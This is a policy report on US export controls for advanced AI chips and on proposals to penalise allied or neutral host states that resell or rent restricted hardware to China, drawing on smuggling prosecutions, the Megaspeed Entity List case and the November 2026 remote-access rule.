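# Penalties for allied states that resell or rent restricted AI hardware to adversaries

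## How the United States controls AI chips after they leave the country

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods or know-how may go abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips from China and several other countries. Those countries may still be able to use chips sold lawfully to a friendly or neutral country, because the buyer may resell them or rent out access to them over the internet. One proposed remedy is to penalize the state where this happens by cutting off its access to AI hardware and tools and imposing economic penalties. The proposal builds on US rules that already apply well beyond US borders.

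In this report, restricted hardware means AI chips, and servers containing them, that need a US licence to go to certain countries or companies. An adversary is a country the United States bars from that hardware, above all China. The term describes US policy and is not this report's own judgement. A host state is any other foreign country where someone imports, stores or runs the hardware. An onward transfer occurs when the host state, or someone in it, gives an adversary the hardware or the use of it.

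### AI chips and who can make them

An AI chip is a processor built to do many multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work inside a modern AI model. Training a model means adjusting billions of stored numbers by repeatedly running large amounts of text or other data through them. A training run of 10^26 arithmetic operations, a size the leading developers have already passed, would take one Nvidia H200, a widely used AI chip, more than 3,000 years at its full rated speed. Developers therefore link tens of thousands of chips in a data centre and run them together for weeks or months. Serving the finished model to millions of users also takes large numbers of chips.

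Few companies design such chips, and fewer still can make them. *Beyond Chips*, from the think tank American Action Forum, cites Stanford's AI Index figures for the last quarter of 2025, when US firms accounted for 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and Nvidia alone for 67 per cent, while China's Huawei held a small but growing share. Nvidia does not own the factories, and its most advanced chips come mainly from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC depends on machines from a small group of suppliers, led by three American companies, Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASML. According to the American Action Forum, the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89 per cent of the value added in chipmaking equipment. A country cut off from this supply chain would have to rebuild most of it at home.

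The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. It sorts chips by a measure of speed called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak. The formula doubles this number because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

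The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, but the bit length halves, so its TPP stays the same. The main entry on the US control list covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H200's is more than three times that. A second test divides TPP by the area of the silicon. It covers slower chips with high performance for their size, which a buyer might otherwise connect in large numbers.

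Regulators can also add up the TPP of all the chips in a building. A November 2026 rule on data centres abroad sets its threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s would reach that threshold.

### Licences, destinations and named companies

An export licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* explains how a seller works out whether it needs one. The seller finds the item's classification number (3A090 for AI chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them) and checks it against the country of final destination. The seller then asks who will use the item and for what, because either can trigger a licence requirement even where the destination does not. BIS reviews applications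 under a published policy, which may be as strict as a "presumption of denial", meaning the applicant should expect a refusal.

These requirements can apply to three kinds of movement, which BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines:

- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Routing it through a third country makes no difference: goods that leave California for Shanghai by way of Singapore count as an export to China.
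- A re-export is a shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another.
- A transfer within a country is a change in the item's end user or end use inside one foreign country. A company in Kuala Lumpur that sells its servers to the firm next door has made one.

The most tightly controlled destinations are in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately.

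The first controls on AI chips, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), targeted China and took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October 2022. The agency said it was concerned that AI models trained on such chips could help China design weapons of mass destruction, modernise its forces and extend surveillance. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the technical thresholds and extended the licence requirement to countries in two more groups, D:1 and D:4, except those also on its lists of closer partners. The extension covered the United Arab Emirates.

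The 2023 rule also applies a presumption of denial to any licence application for a firm that is headquartered in a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the firm operates, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in Penang.

The Entity List restricts exports to named foreign companies and other bodies, wherever they are based. Once BIS has listed one, a supplier usually needs a licence to send it anything under US export jurisdiction, including ordinary goods that could otherwise be exported without one. BIS can list a trading company in Singapore as readily as a laboratory in Beijing, and the listing does not apply to other companies in the same place.

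The United States can still license some AI chip exports to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. One caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States.

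### Why US rules follow a chip abroad

The United States bases its claim to control a server in Malaysia on the server itself, regardless of who owns it. An item made in the United States stays under US export jurisdiction wherever it goes, and the Bureau of Industry and Security tells foreign buyers that this holds however many times they resell it. That rule alone would miss most advanced AI chips, which are made in Taiwan.

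Two further rules extend US controls to foreign-made goods. Under the older one, a foreign product is covered if controlled American components exceed a set share of its value, generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for the most heavily sanctioned destinations. The other, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how a product was made, so it can cover an item with no American parts.

The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing has a product test and a destination test. A chip or computer meets the first if it has a restricted classification and is made directly from specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is made that way. It meets the second if someone knows it is going anywhere in the world, so this test excludes almost nothing. Because advanced chip factories depend on American tools and software, nearly every advanced AI chip is under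 US jurisdiction as soon as it is made. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026 even as it formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an unenforced plan to license AI chips worldwide.

US jurisdiction over an item does not by itself mean that anyone needs a licence to move it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, obeying US rules does not excuse a company from obeying foreign ones, or vice versa. The agency may check shipments abroad, but its officials are to act consistently with the host government's laws as far as possible, so US rules can apply to a server in a building that US inspectors cannot easily enter.

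Suppose a company in California designs a chip with the H200's performance, a Taiwanese factory makes it, a Taiwanese assembler builds it into a server, and a company in Malaysia buys the server.

1. The designer sends its files to the factory. Transmitting technology out of the United States is an export.
2. The factory makes the chip. The foreign direct product rule brings it under US jurisdiction, although the chip has never been in America. When the factory comes to ship an advanced logic chip, it must also start from the presumption that it is a restricted data-centre chip.
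3. The assembler builds the chip into a server. The same rule covers computers classified under 4A090, so mounting the chip among Taiwanese parts does not free it.
4. The assembler ships the server to Malaysia. This is a re-export. Since 19 November 2026 it has needed a licence because of the destination, under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), unless the buyer belongs to a US-headquartered company and the supplier meets reporting requirements.
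5. The buyer sells the server to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. The server has stayed in Malaysia, but this is a transfer within the country, and the headquarters rule requires a licence that BIS will presumptively refuse.
6. The buyer instead ships the server to Shenzhen. That is a re-export to a D:5 country, also under a presumption of denial. The easier review that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January 2026 covers only exports from the United States, so the Malaysian reseller cannot use it.

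The buyer can also keep the server and rent it over the internet to a customer in Shenzhen. The hardware does not move or change owners. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power in this way, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule restricts this practice for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

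### Which host states are allies

People who discuss penalties for "allied" states often mean little more than states that are not adversaries. The eight states they mention most often have very different ties to the United States, and those ties do not match how the licensing rules treat them.

| State | Relationship to the United States | Licence needed for AI chips because of destination, late 2026 |
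|---|---|---|
| Japan | Treaty ally, under the 1960 security treaty | No |
| Netherlands | Treaty ally, as a founding member of NATO | No |
| Thailand | Treaty ally, under the 1954 Manila Pact; major non-NATO ally since 2003 | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Brazil | Party to the 1947 Rio Treaty on hemispheric defence; major non-NATO ally since 2019; also a member of the BRICS group with China and Russia | Yes, since November 2026 |
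| Singapore | Close security partner that hosts visiting US forces; no mutual defence treaty | Yes, since November 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | Defence partner that hosts US forces; no mutual defence treaty | Yes, under the 2023 rule |
| Malaysia | Trade and security partner; officially non-aligned | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Indonesia | Trade and security partner; officially non-aligned; BRICS member | Yes, since November 2026 |

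"Major non-NATO ally" is a status in US law that eases arms sales and military research but carries no promise of defence. Thailand and Brazil both hold it, and BIS still put them under the new requirement because it judged countries by the risk of diversion, meaning that hardware ends up somewhere its export terms do not allow. Japan and the Netherlands also stand apart because they supply machines that chipmakers need, so a quarrel with either would endanger cooperation that the controls on China depend on.

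### Who pays when a chip goes astray

Under US export law, the parties to a transaction bear both the duties and the penalties. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists prison, fines and the loss of export licences for individuals, and fines, probation and compulsory audits for companies. In July 2025, a US supplier of chip-design software agreed to a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures over exports to a Chinese body on the Entity List. In January 2026, a European company settled for $1.5 million because its subsidiary in China had transferred chipmaking items to a listed factory within China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also cut off a foreign re-exporter from all American goods.

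The host state usually faces no penalty. A government that lets servers through its port has not bought, sold or shipped them, and it may be collecting taxes and investment from the firms that did. In the smuggling cases that Morrison Foerster describe, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore appear as stops on the route or as false destinations, while the defendants are individuals, some working through small companies. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns in its November 2026 rule that the Commerce Department "will consider a range of consequences" for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system, though the rule does not commit the department to imposing any of them.

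## The proposal to penalise states and the case for it

The warning in the November 2026 rule does not specify which countries the Commerce Department would penalise, for what, or how heavily. Under a more definite proposal, if a state resells or rents restricted hardware to an adversary, the United States would cut that state off from AI hardware and tools and impose economic penalties on it.

Governments seldom trade in servers themselves, so the proposal would do little unless it also covered states that let companies on their territory do so. "Tools" could mean chip-design software, chipmaking machines or access to the best AI models. The economic penalties could range from a tariff on the state's exports to restrictions on its banks.

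### Who has proposed it

None of the proposals below combines all these parts. Some would penalise states, but for other conduct or only by withholding chips. Others would penalise only companies.

The House of Representatives' committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has come closest to proposing such penalties. On 2 January 2025, as the Biden administration was finishing its worldwide licensing plan, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked the commerce secretary to set "clear redlines" for countries that wanted American technology (Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). They wrote that no country with a Chinese military base should receive advanced chips, and that a country hosting Huawei's cloud computing equipment should face limits on obtaining the weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model) of powerful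 proprietary models. Both rules would penalise states for their ties to China, whether or not they had passed on any chips.

On 29 January the same two members told the national security adviser that "countries like Singapore" should face strict licensing unless they were willing to crack down on shipments passing through to China (Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). They noted that Singapore had accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter, although Nvidia had disclosed that most of the goods went to users elsewhere. The figure shows that orders pass through Singapore, but not that the goods went on to China. As in the full proposal, the penalty would depend on the government's own conduct, but it would be a licence requirement with no economic measure attached. BIS has since placed a licence requirement on Singapore, but based it on the risk of diversion, which can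 be high even where a government is diligent.

On 27 June, Moolenaar wrote alone to the next commerce secretary, proposing conditions for chip agreements with states such as the United Arab Emirates. In this letter, the Select Committee on the CCP (2025) said that partner nations "must choose sides". It said they should adopt export controls equivalent to America's and keep Chinese companies and nationals out of their AI data centres, in person and over the internet. These conditions cover both resale and rental. Moolenaar named no penalty for breaking them, though he wanted the United States to keep the right to revise the terms.

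The Select Committee on the CCP's 2026 report proposes no penalties for host states. Its eight recommendations are aimed at exporters, chip factories, cloud providers and Chinese companies. Cloud providers would need a licence to give Chinese firms access to controlled chips, and exported chips would carry security features to detect diversion. Exporters would face higher civil and criminal penalties, and chief executives would have to certify high-risk licence applications personally. When BIS issued its November rule, Moolenaar praised it in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) but did not ask for further action against the countries involved.

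David Feith, a former National Security Council official, made a similar argument to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) called Southeast Asia "an apparent hotbed for chip smuggling", but he proposed no penalty on the region's governments. He wanted Congress to pass a package of export-control bills and supervise BIS more closely, and he criticised the agency for adding too few companies to the Entity List.

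The economic half of the proposal has a precedent in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan, as quoted in Business Ghana's *Trump's AI Action Plan aims to block chip exports to China*, says allies should "follow U.S. controls, and not backfill", meaning they should not sell China the goods that American companies may no longer supply. The administration would use the foreign direct product rule and "secondary tariffs", which are tariffs on one country for its dealings with another, against allies that did so. However, the plan proposes cooperation to address the diversion of AI chips through third countries. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes that part as joint enforcement with allies, and the tariffs as the "stick" for those that do not align their export controls.

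Researchers have mostly approached the question through treaties. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would refuse large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with AI safety rules, and could reconsider once the state complied. Denial of chips is the only penalty, and states would face it mainly for weak AI regulation, although members would also have to track their chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a blunter option, a presumption of denial for countries that are not close US allies, which those countries could not overcome by policing their resellers well.

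Two other papers propose penalties only for companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a facility in Singapore that acquires chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China. It proposes fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments for "the offending party", which in this example is the facility. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a worldwide means of halting dangerous training runs, and its penalties are seizing illicit chips and fining data centres.

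### What a scheme has to decide

The most important choice in designing a penalty is whether to punish a transfer itself or a government's failure to act on one. To punish the transfer, officials in Washington need to know only where the hardware went, but they may penalise an honest government that tried to prevent it. To punish inaction, they must also judge what the government knew and could have done. Penalties for rental also need a threshold, since almost any commercial data centre may have a few Chinese customers.

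Someone must then decide whether the trigger has been met. BIS has the licensing records, but a penalty on a state also affects trade and military ties, which are outside the agency's remit. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written even the November 2026 rule. Belfield would give the judgement to an international agency, so that no single exporting country could use it to settle another quarrel. The decision-maker also needs a standard of proof, and a stricter standard leaves more time for the hardware to disappear.

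The choice of opening penalty affects who is harmed. Withholding chips reduces the stock available for diversion, though chips already in the country keep working. A tariff hurts exporters in unrelated industries, such as furniture or palm oil. Starting with a country cut-off, which denies restricted hardware to everyone in a country, also costs American suppliers their sales there. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that too much emphasis on control would shut US technology companies out of major foreign markets. It preferred to use chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states", which means bargaining before any offence.

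If penalties are to rise with the size of the transfer, the scheme needs a unit of measurement. Moolenaar warned in his June 2025 letter that a reported cap of 500,000 advanced chips a year for the Emirates looked fixed but would allow more computing power every year as chips improved. A penalty scale based on the number of chips would have the same problem, so total processing performance (TPP) would be a better measure.

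The last choice is how a state regains access. The penalty could expire on a set date or end when the state has taken agreed steps, such as prosecuting the resellers or opening data centres to inspection. If a state could not regain access, it would gain nothing by starting to cooperate. In their first January 2025 letter, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked BIS to update its country rules more than once a year, based partly on each nation's willingness to cooperate. Such frequent reviews would let a reformed government recover its supply before its data centres fell a chip generation behind.

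Two invented versions show how far apart these choices can lead.

| Choice | Automatic and total | Graduated, with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Transfers to an adversary above 12,000,000 TPP in a year, whoever makes them | A government's failure to act within 90 days of a US report |
| Who decides | BIS, with no discretion above the threshold | Several US departments together, after hearing the government |
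| Proof | The hardware, or its use, reached an adversary | The government also knew and could have acted |
| First penalty | Country cut-off and tariffs at once | Licence requirement for the whole country |
| Escalation | None, because the full penalty comes first | A yearly quota, then a cut-off, then tariffs |
| Regaining access | After three years | When the state completes agreed steps |

Suppose a reseller in a host state sends 1,000 H200 chips to Shenzhen. Their combined TPP is about 15.8 million, so under the automatic version the whole country loses its supply, even if its own customs officers discovered the shipment and reported it to Washington. Officers in other countries would learn to keep such discoveries quiet. Under the graduated version, the government faces no penalty if it investigates and arrests the reseller within 90 days. But the chips are still in Shenzhen, and a less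 willing government could use each 90-day period to appear to investigate while more shipments left.

The one real advantage of the automatic version is that a friendly government cannot persuade Washington to waive the penalty. Under the graduated version, Washington would learn more about which governments are trying to prevent resale and rental. That version also makes sense when the United States needs many of these states for other things.

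### Why penalise the state and not the company

A penalty on a state would last, because a state cannot dissolve itself and register under a new name. Smugglers can easily replace a company. They need a registered name, an address and a bank account, and when BIS lists one company they can register another. In a case that became public in Singapore in February 2025, the supposed buyer of Nvidia-powered servers was a shell company called Luxuriate Your Life, according to the Select Committee's 2026 report. A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary that BIS has not yet listed. BIS briefly closed this route with a rule covering foreign companies at least half owned by a listed one, but the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation, Feith told the senators.

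This argument is sound for small resellers but much weaker for data centres. The Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. An operator with that much equipment cannot disappear quickly, and it will want newer chips in a year or two, which BIS can threaten to withhold from that operator alone.

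Because shell companies are easy to replace, there is reason to hold someone more permanent responsible. That could be the host state, but it could also be the firms that build the servers and sell them to the shell companies. The committee found that many exporters neglect to check their customers because the law tightly caps civil penalties. Raising the caps would put pressure on firms that have too much to lose to disappear, without cutting off supply to lawful buyers in the host state.

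A stronger argument is that the host state can investigate diversion in ways the United States cannot. Its customs officers can open crates, its company registrar can demand the names of a firm's owners, and its police can search warehouses. In the Singapore case, police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, which no US agency could have done there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the related point that export controls assume diversion through third countries can be detected but do not provide the means to detect it. If Washington cannot detect diversion in the host state but the host government can, a penalty gives that government a reason to investigate.

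Technology may reduce this dependence. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a chip could estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks. That is usually enough to identify the country, so Washington could learn of a smuggled chip without asking anyone. The method would not reveal a sale to a nearby firm, and it does not help with rental, because the chip stays where the seller declared it. For rental, the relevant evidence is the data centre's customer list, which the local government can demand to see. The case for relying on the host state is therefore strongest for rental.

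A state may also have the legal power to inspect shipments but too few trained inspectors. A penalty would give it a reason to inspect without providing the staff, and a small customs service may be unable to tell a restricted server from an ordinary one. In some cases the records that would reveal the scheme are in another country. Two of the front companies in the committee's report operated from Tampa and Los Angeles and shipped their goods through Malaysia and either Thailand or Singapore. A Malaysian port official would have seen a shipment from an American company, but the evidence about who was behind it was in the United States.

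The remaining argument is that a host state gains financially from a data centre that serves Chinese customers, while any damage to American security falls on others. Belfield compares a country that attracts AI business through lax rules to a tax haven and calls it a "compute haven". He expects that other states would refuse to supply chips to a country that undercut their rules. A penalty would make the government that tolerates the trade bear some of the consequences. It would also give every lawful buyer of chips in the country a reason to press that government to act.

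A quota could produce some of the same effect without requiring Washington to prove who was at fault. The German research institute MERICS noted that the national caps planned in January 2025 would discourage countries from selling to China out of a limited supply. Each chip that leaks abroad leaves one fewer for local companies and universities. However, the caps would also apply to states that had done nothing wrong.

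The argument from profit fits some trades better than others. A government earns little from servers that spend a week in a warehouse on their way to China, so if it fails to stop them, the likelier reasons are the cost of inspections and honest traders' complaints about delays. The argument fits large data centres better, because a host state may have spent years seeking the investment. But US rules long did not restrict rental, and Feith described a further gap that opened in 2025 and apparently let subsidiaries of Chinese companies in Malaysia or Singapore buy the most advanced chips without breaking US rules. BIS addressed that gap only with guidance on 31 May 2026. A government that welcomed such customers before then was allowing business that Washington also allowed, so its record from those years is poor evidence that it would put profit ahead of a clear prohibition.

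## How restricted chips and computing power reach adversaries

Whether a host state could have stopped an onward transfer depends largely on whether the chips leave the country. Servers that a reseller ships to China may spend a few days in a port among thousands of other crates, but servers that a data centre rents to a Chinese company stay for years in a building that needed planning permission and a large electricity connection. Until November 2026, US law also treated the two trades differently. Sending the servers to China without a licence was a crime, while most of the industry considered it legal to rent them to Chinese companies.

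### How resale works

The known smuggling schemes follow a similar pattern. A buyer in China wants servers that the manufacturer is not allowed to sell to it. An intermediary, often a new company with no trading history, orders them and declares that they are for a customer in a permitted country. The seller accepts the declaration and ships the servers. The intermediary, or someone working with it, then sends them on to China or Hong Kong with false paperwork.

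The host state has several chances to notice, but they fall to different agencies.

| Stage | Who in the host state could see it | Why it may look ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| The intermediary registers as a company | Company registrar | New trading companies register every day |
| Money arrives from abroad | Banks and financial regulators | Foreign investors pay for much of the equipment in local data centres |
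| The servers arrive | Customs | Until November 2026 most host states could import them without a US licence |
| The servers should go into use | Electricity companies and planning authorities | These bodies have no reason to look at import records |
| The servers leave | Customs | Trading hubs re-export a large part of what they import |

A government would learn the most by combining information from the third and fourth stages, because it is hard to explain why a company would import thousands of AI chips with nowhere to run them.

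Customs officers inspecting individual shipments have a much harder task. An eight-chip server of the H100 or H200 generation sold for roughly $300,000 in 2024 and weighed about 130 kilograms. At that price, $160 million buys a little over 500 servers, weighing about 70 tonnes in total. Singapore's Changi Airport alone handled around two million tonnes of freight that year.

Where a host state is only a false destination on the documents, its customs service has no shipment to inspect.

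### The smuggling cases

The US government announced one of its largest smuggling cases, Operation Gatekeeper, on 8 December 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Texas man and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The total includes attempts, so it overstates what reached buyers. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) noted that prosecutors presented such violations as serious national security crimes rather than technical compliance lapses.

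Prosecutors charged two other men in the Gatekeeper investigation. They alleged that intermediaries told sellers the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries such as Taiwan and Thailand, then collected the chips in American warehouses. If that is right, the best place to stop the scheme was inside the United States.

In other cases, the hardware did pass through host states. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The completed shipments contained about 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and US agents stopped two later shipments. Singapore prosecutors brought a far larger case in February 2025, charging three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use their servers. The country's home affairs minister valued the servers at about $390 million and said that they had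 gone on to Malaysia and that investigators did not yet know whether they had stayed there.

In March 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro Computer, including one of its founders, for conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors said that this company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers since 2024, a total that is not limited to those sent to China, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. They also alleged that the conspirators had deceived people sent to check on the equipment. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

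A separate case that month concerned an alleged plan to obtain servers for China through a Thai front company. Later in 2026, news organisations linked a Bangkok firm that had a role in Thailand's national AI plans to the diversion of Nvidia hardware. Those reports are also allegations, and the firm's role does not show that officials knew what it did with its servers. But it does make it harder for them to plead ignorance, because a ministry that chooses a company to build national computing capacity can reasonably ask to see the computers, whereas it would have no reason to ask this of an unknown trading firm.

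By November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". In the cases described here, prosecutors have not accused any host government of taking part.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia hardware for data centres, has become the most prominent case. According to Singapore company records cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), it registered in 2015 as 7Road International, then took its present name and changed ownership in March 2023. A new Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner that November. Liang also reported that Bloomberg had described Megaspeed as the spinoff of a Chinese gaming enterprise and the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg calculated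 that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring turned up suspicious activity. According to the Department of Justice, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the following month. Also in June, officers from BIS and Singaporean law enforcement visited Megaspeed together for an end-use check, an inspection to confirm that exported hardware is located and used as the buyer declared, and interviewed the company's chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. The Justice Department has not published the results of the check.

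Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, had a financial arrangement with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The Straits Times reported that the arrangement was allegedly for buying Nvidia servers. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

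On 23 November 2026, BIS added seven companies to the Entity List:

- Megaspeed and its parent Swiftdata, in Singapore
- three Megaspeed subsidiaries in Malaysia, including Speedmatrix
- a subsidiary in Thailand
- Alibaba's company, Apex

BIS will review licence applications for all seven companies under a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced computing hardware. BIS did not state that any diversion had taken place. Showing a significant risk is a much lower standard than the one for a criminal conviction.

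Megaspeed has said it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). On 12 November, before the listing, it announced that it had hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips and independently verify its compliance with export controls. It did not answer Liang's questions about the listing.

An inventory could largely settle whether the hardware was resold or rented. If it is missing, someone has probably resold it, and US law has prohibited unlicensed resale to China throughout Megaspeed's time in the business. If the servers are in Johor and Alibaba has been using them, no chips have gone to China and the case depends on the law governing rental of computing power. The $4.6 billion figure can't distinguish between these possibilities because it measures only what the affiliates imported.

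BIS listed the companies 17 months after the joint inspection of Megaspeed's premises and at least two years after the investigation began. Singapore's police had helped with the inspection, while most of the subsidiaries were in Malaysia and Thailand. Anyone who wanted to penalise a government over Megaspeed would have to consider this timing and decide which of the three governments was responsible, and for what.

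### How a Chinese company rents chips abroad

In a typical rental, a company in Malaysia or Thailand buys servers and installs them in a data centre it owns or in leased space. A Chinese customer signs a contract for a set number of chips and a set period, often several years. Its engineers connect over the internet, upload their data and software, then start and monitor the training run much as they would on servers in Beijing.

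A company that trains a model on rented servers abroad needs to bring home only the model. A model with a trillion stored numbers, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The training data can take up far more space, but people can also carry it on hard drives. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on rented Nvidia servers and taken the results back.

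Distance makes little difference to training, because the chips exchange data mainly with one another. It matters slightly more when a company serves a finished model to users in China, since each answer has to travel from overseas, but the delay is a fraction of a second.

For the United States, rental has one clear advantage over smuggling, because the operator can disconnect the customer. Once a server has been smuggled into Shenzhen, its new owner can use it until it wears out. A Chinese military laboratory would also have good reason not to send secret work to a data center in Johor, where the operator controls the machines. Rental suits commercial companies better, but a company could still train a general-purpose model abroad and later supply it to the military at home. BIS fears this, and when it announced its November rule, it described remote computing through third countries as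 a way to circumvent existing restrictions.

The host state can hardly overlook large-scale rental. The Malaysian site where ByteDance was reportedly using about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips would need more than 60 megawatts for its servers, before cooling, which is roughly the average demand of 50,000 American homes. A state electricity company has to plan for such a load. The government may also have courted the project. Mustaffa (2026) reported in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud computing investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that some projects depended on demand from Chinese AI firms.

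Officials who know about a data center may still not know who is using its chips. An operator can rent a hall to a local cloud company, which rents the servers to a Singapore subsidiary, which works for its parent company in China. The contracts are private, and until recently no one was legally required to show them to the government.

### Whether rental was legal before November 2026

Most companies and their lawyers thought that US export controls did not cover renting out computing power, relying on opinions that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in 2009 and 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS also held that a company exported nothing when it let foreigners use a program on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. By the same logic,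 a company in Shenzhen that rents an H200 in Johor receives the results of calculations but not the chip.

In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export-control law, which suggests that the House, too, saw a gap in the existing law. The bill did not become law.

In May 2025, however, BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a customer headquartered in China would use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The 2023 headquarters rule also still applied to Chinese companies that wanted to own the chips, since no opinion on cloud computing exempted them.

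The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now disputes how far the earlier permission went. Morrison Foerster reported that in the November rule the agency made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access. BIS could draw on the wording of the older headquarters rule, which it summarises as applying to chips sent "for" companies with a Chinese parent. If an operator bought 10,000 chips because one Chinese client had ordered them, paid for them with that client's money and reserved them for the client's sole use, BIS could argue that the operator owned them in name only and that the supplier had sent them for the client.

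The Bureau of Industry and Security called the new restriction on rental "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing controls did not already cover it. The stronger reading is that ordinary cloud rental was legal, and that the doubtful cases are those in which the customer financed or controlled the hardware. The reported arrangement between Alibaba's subsidiary and Speedmatrix could be such a case, depending on terms that are not public.

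Existing operators have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence to keep supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. After that, the difference between a cloud contract and disguised ownership will matter less for new business.

### How many chips and how much computing power

No one records illegal sales, so estimates of smuggling rely on partial evidence. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Their evidence included press investigations of individual sellers, which show that a trade exists but not what share of it the reporters found. The upper end of the range is more than ten times the lower,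 and that width is more informative than the median.

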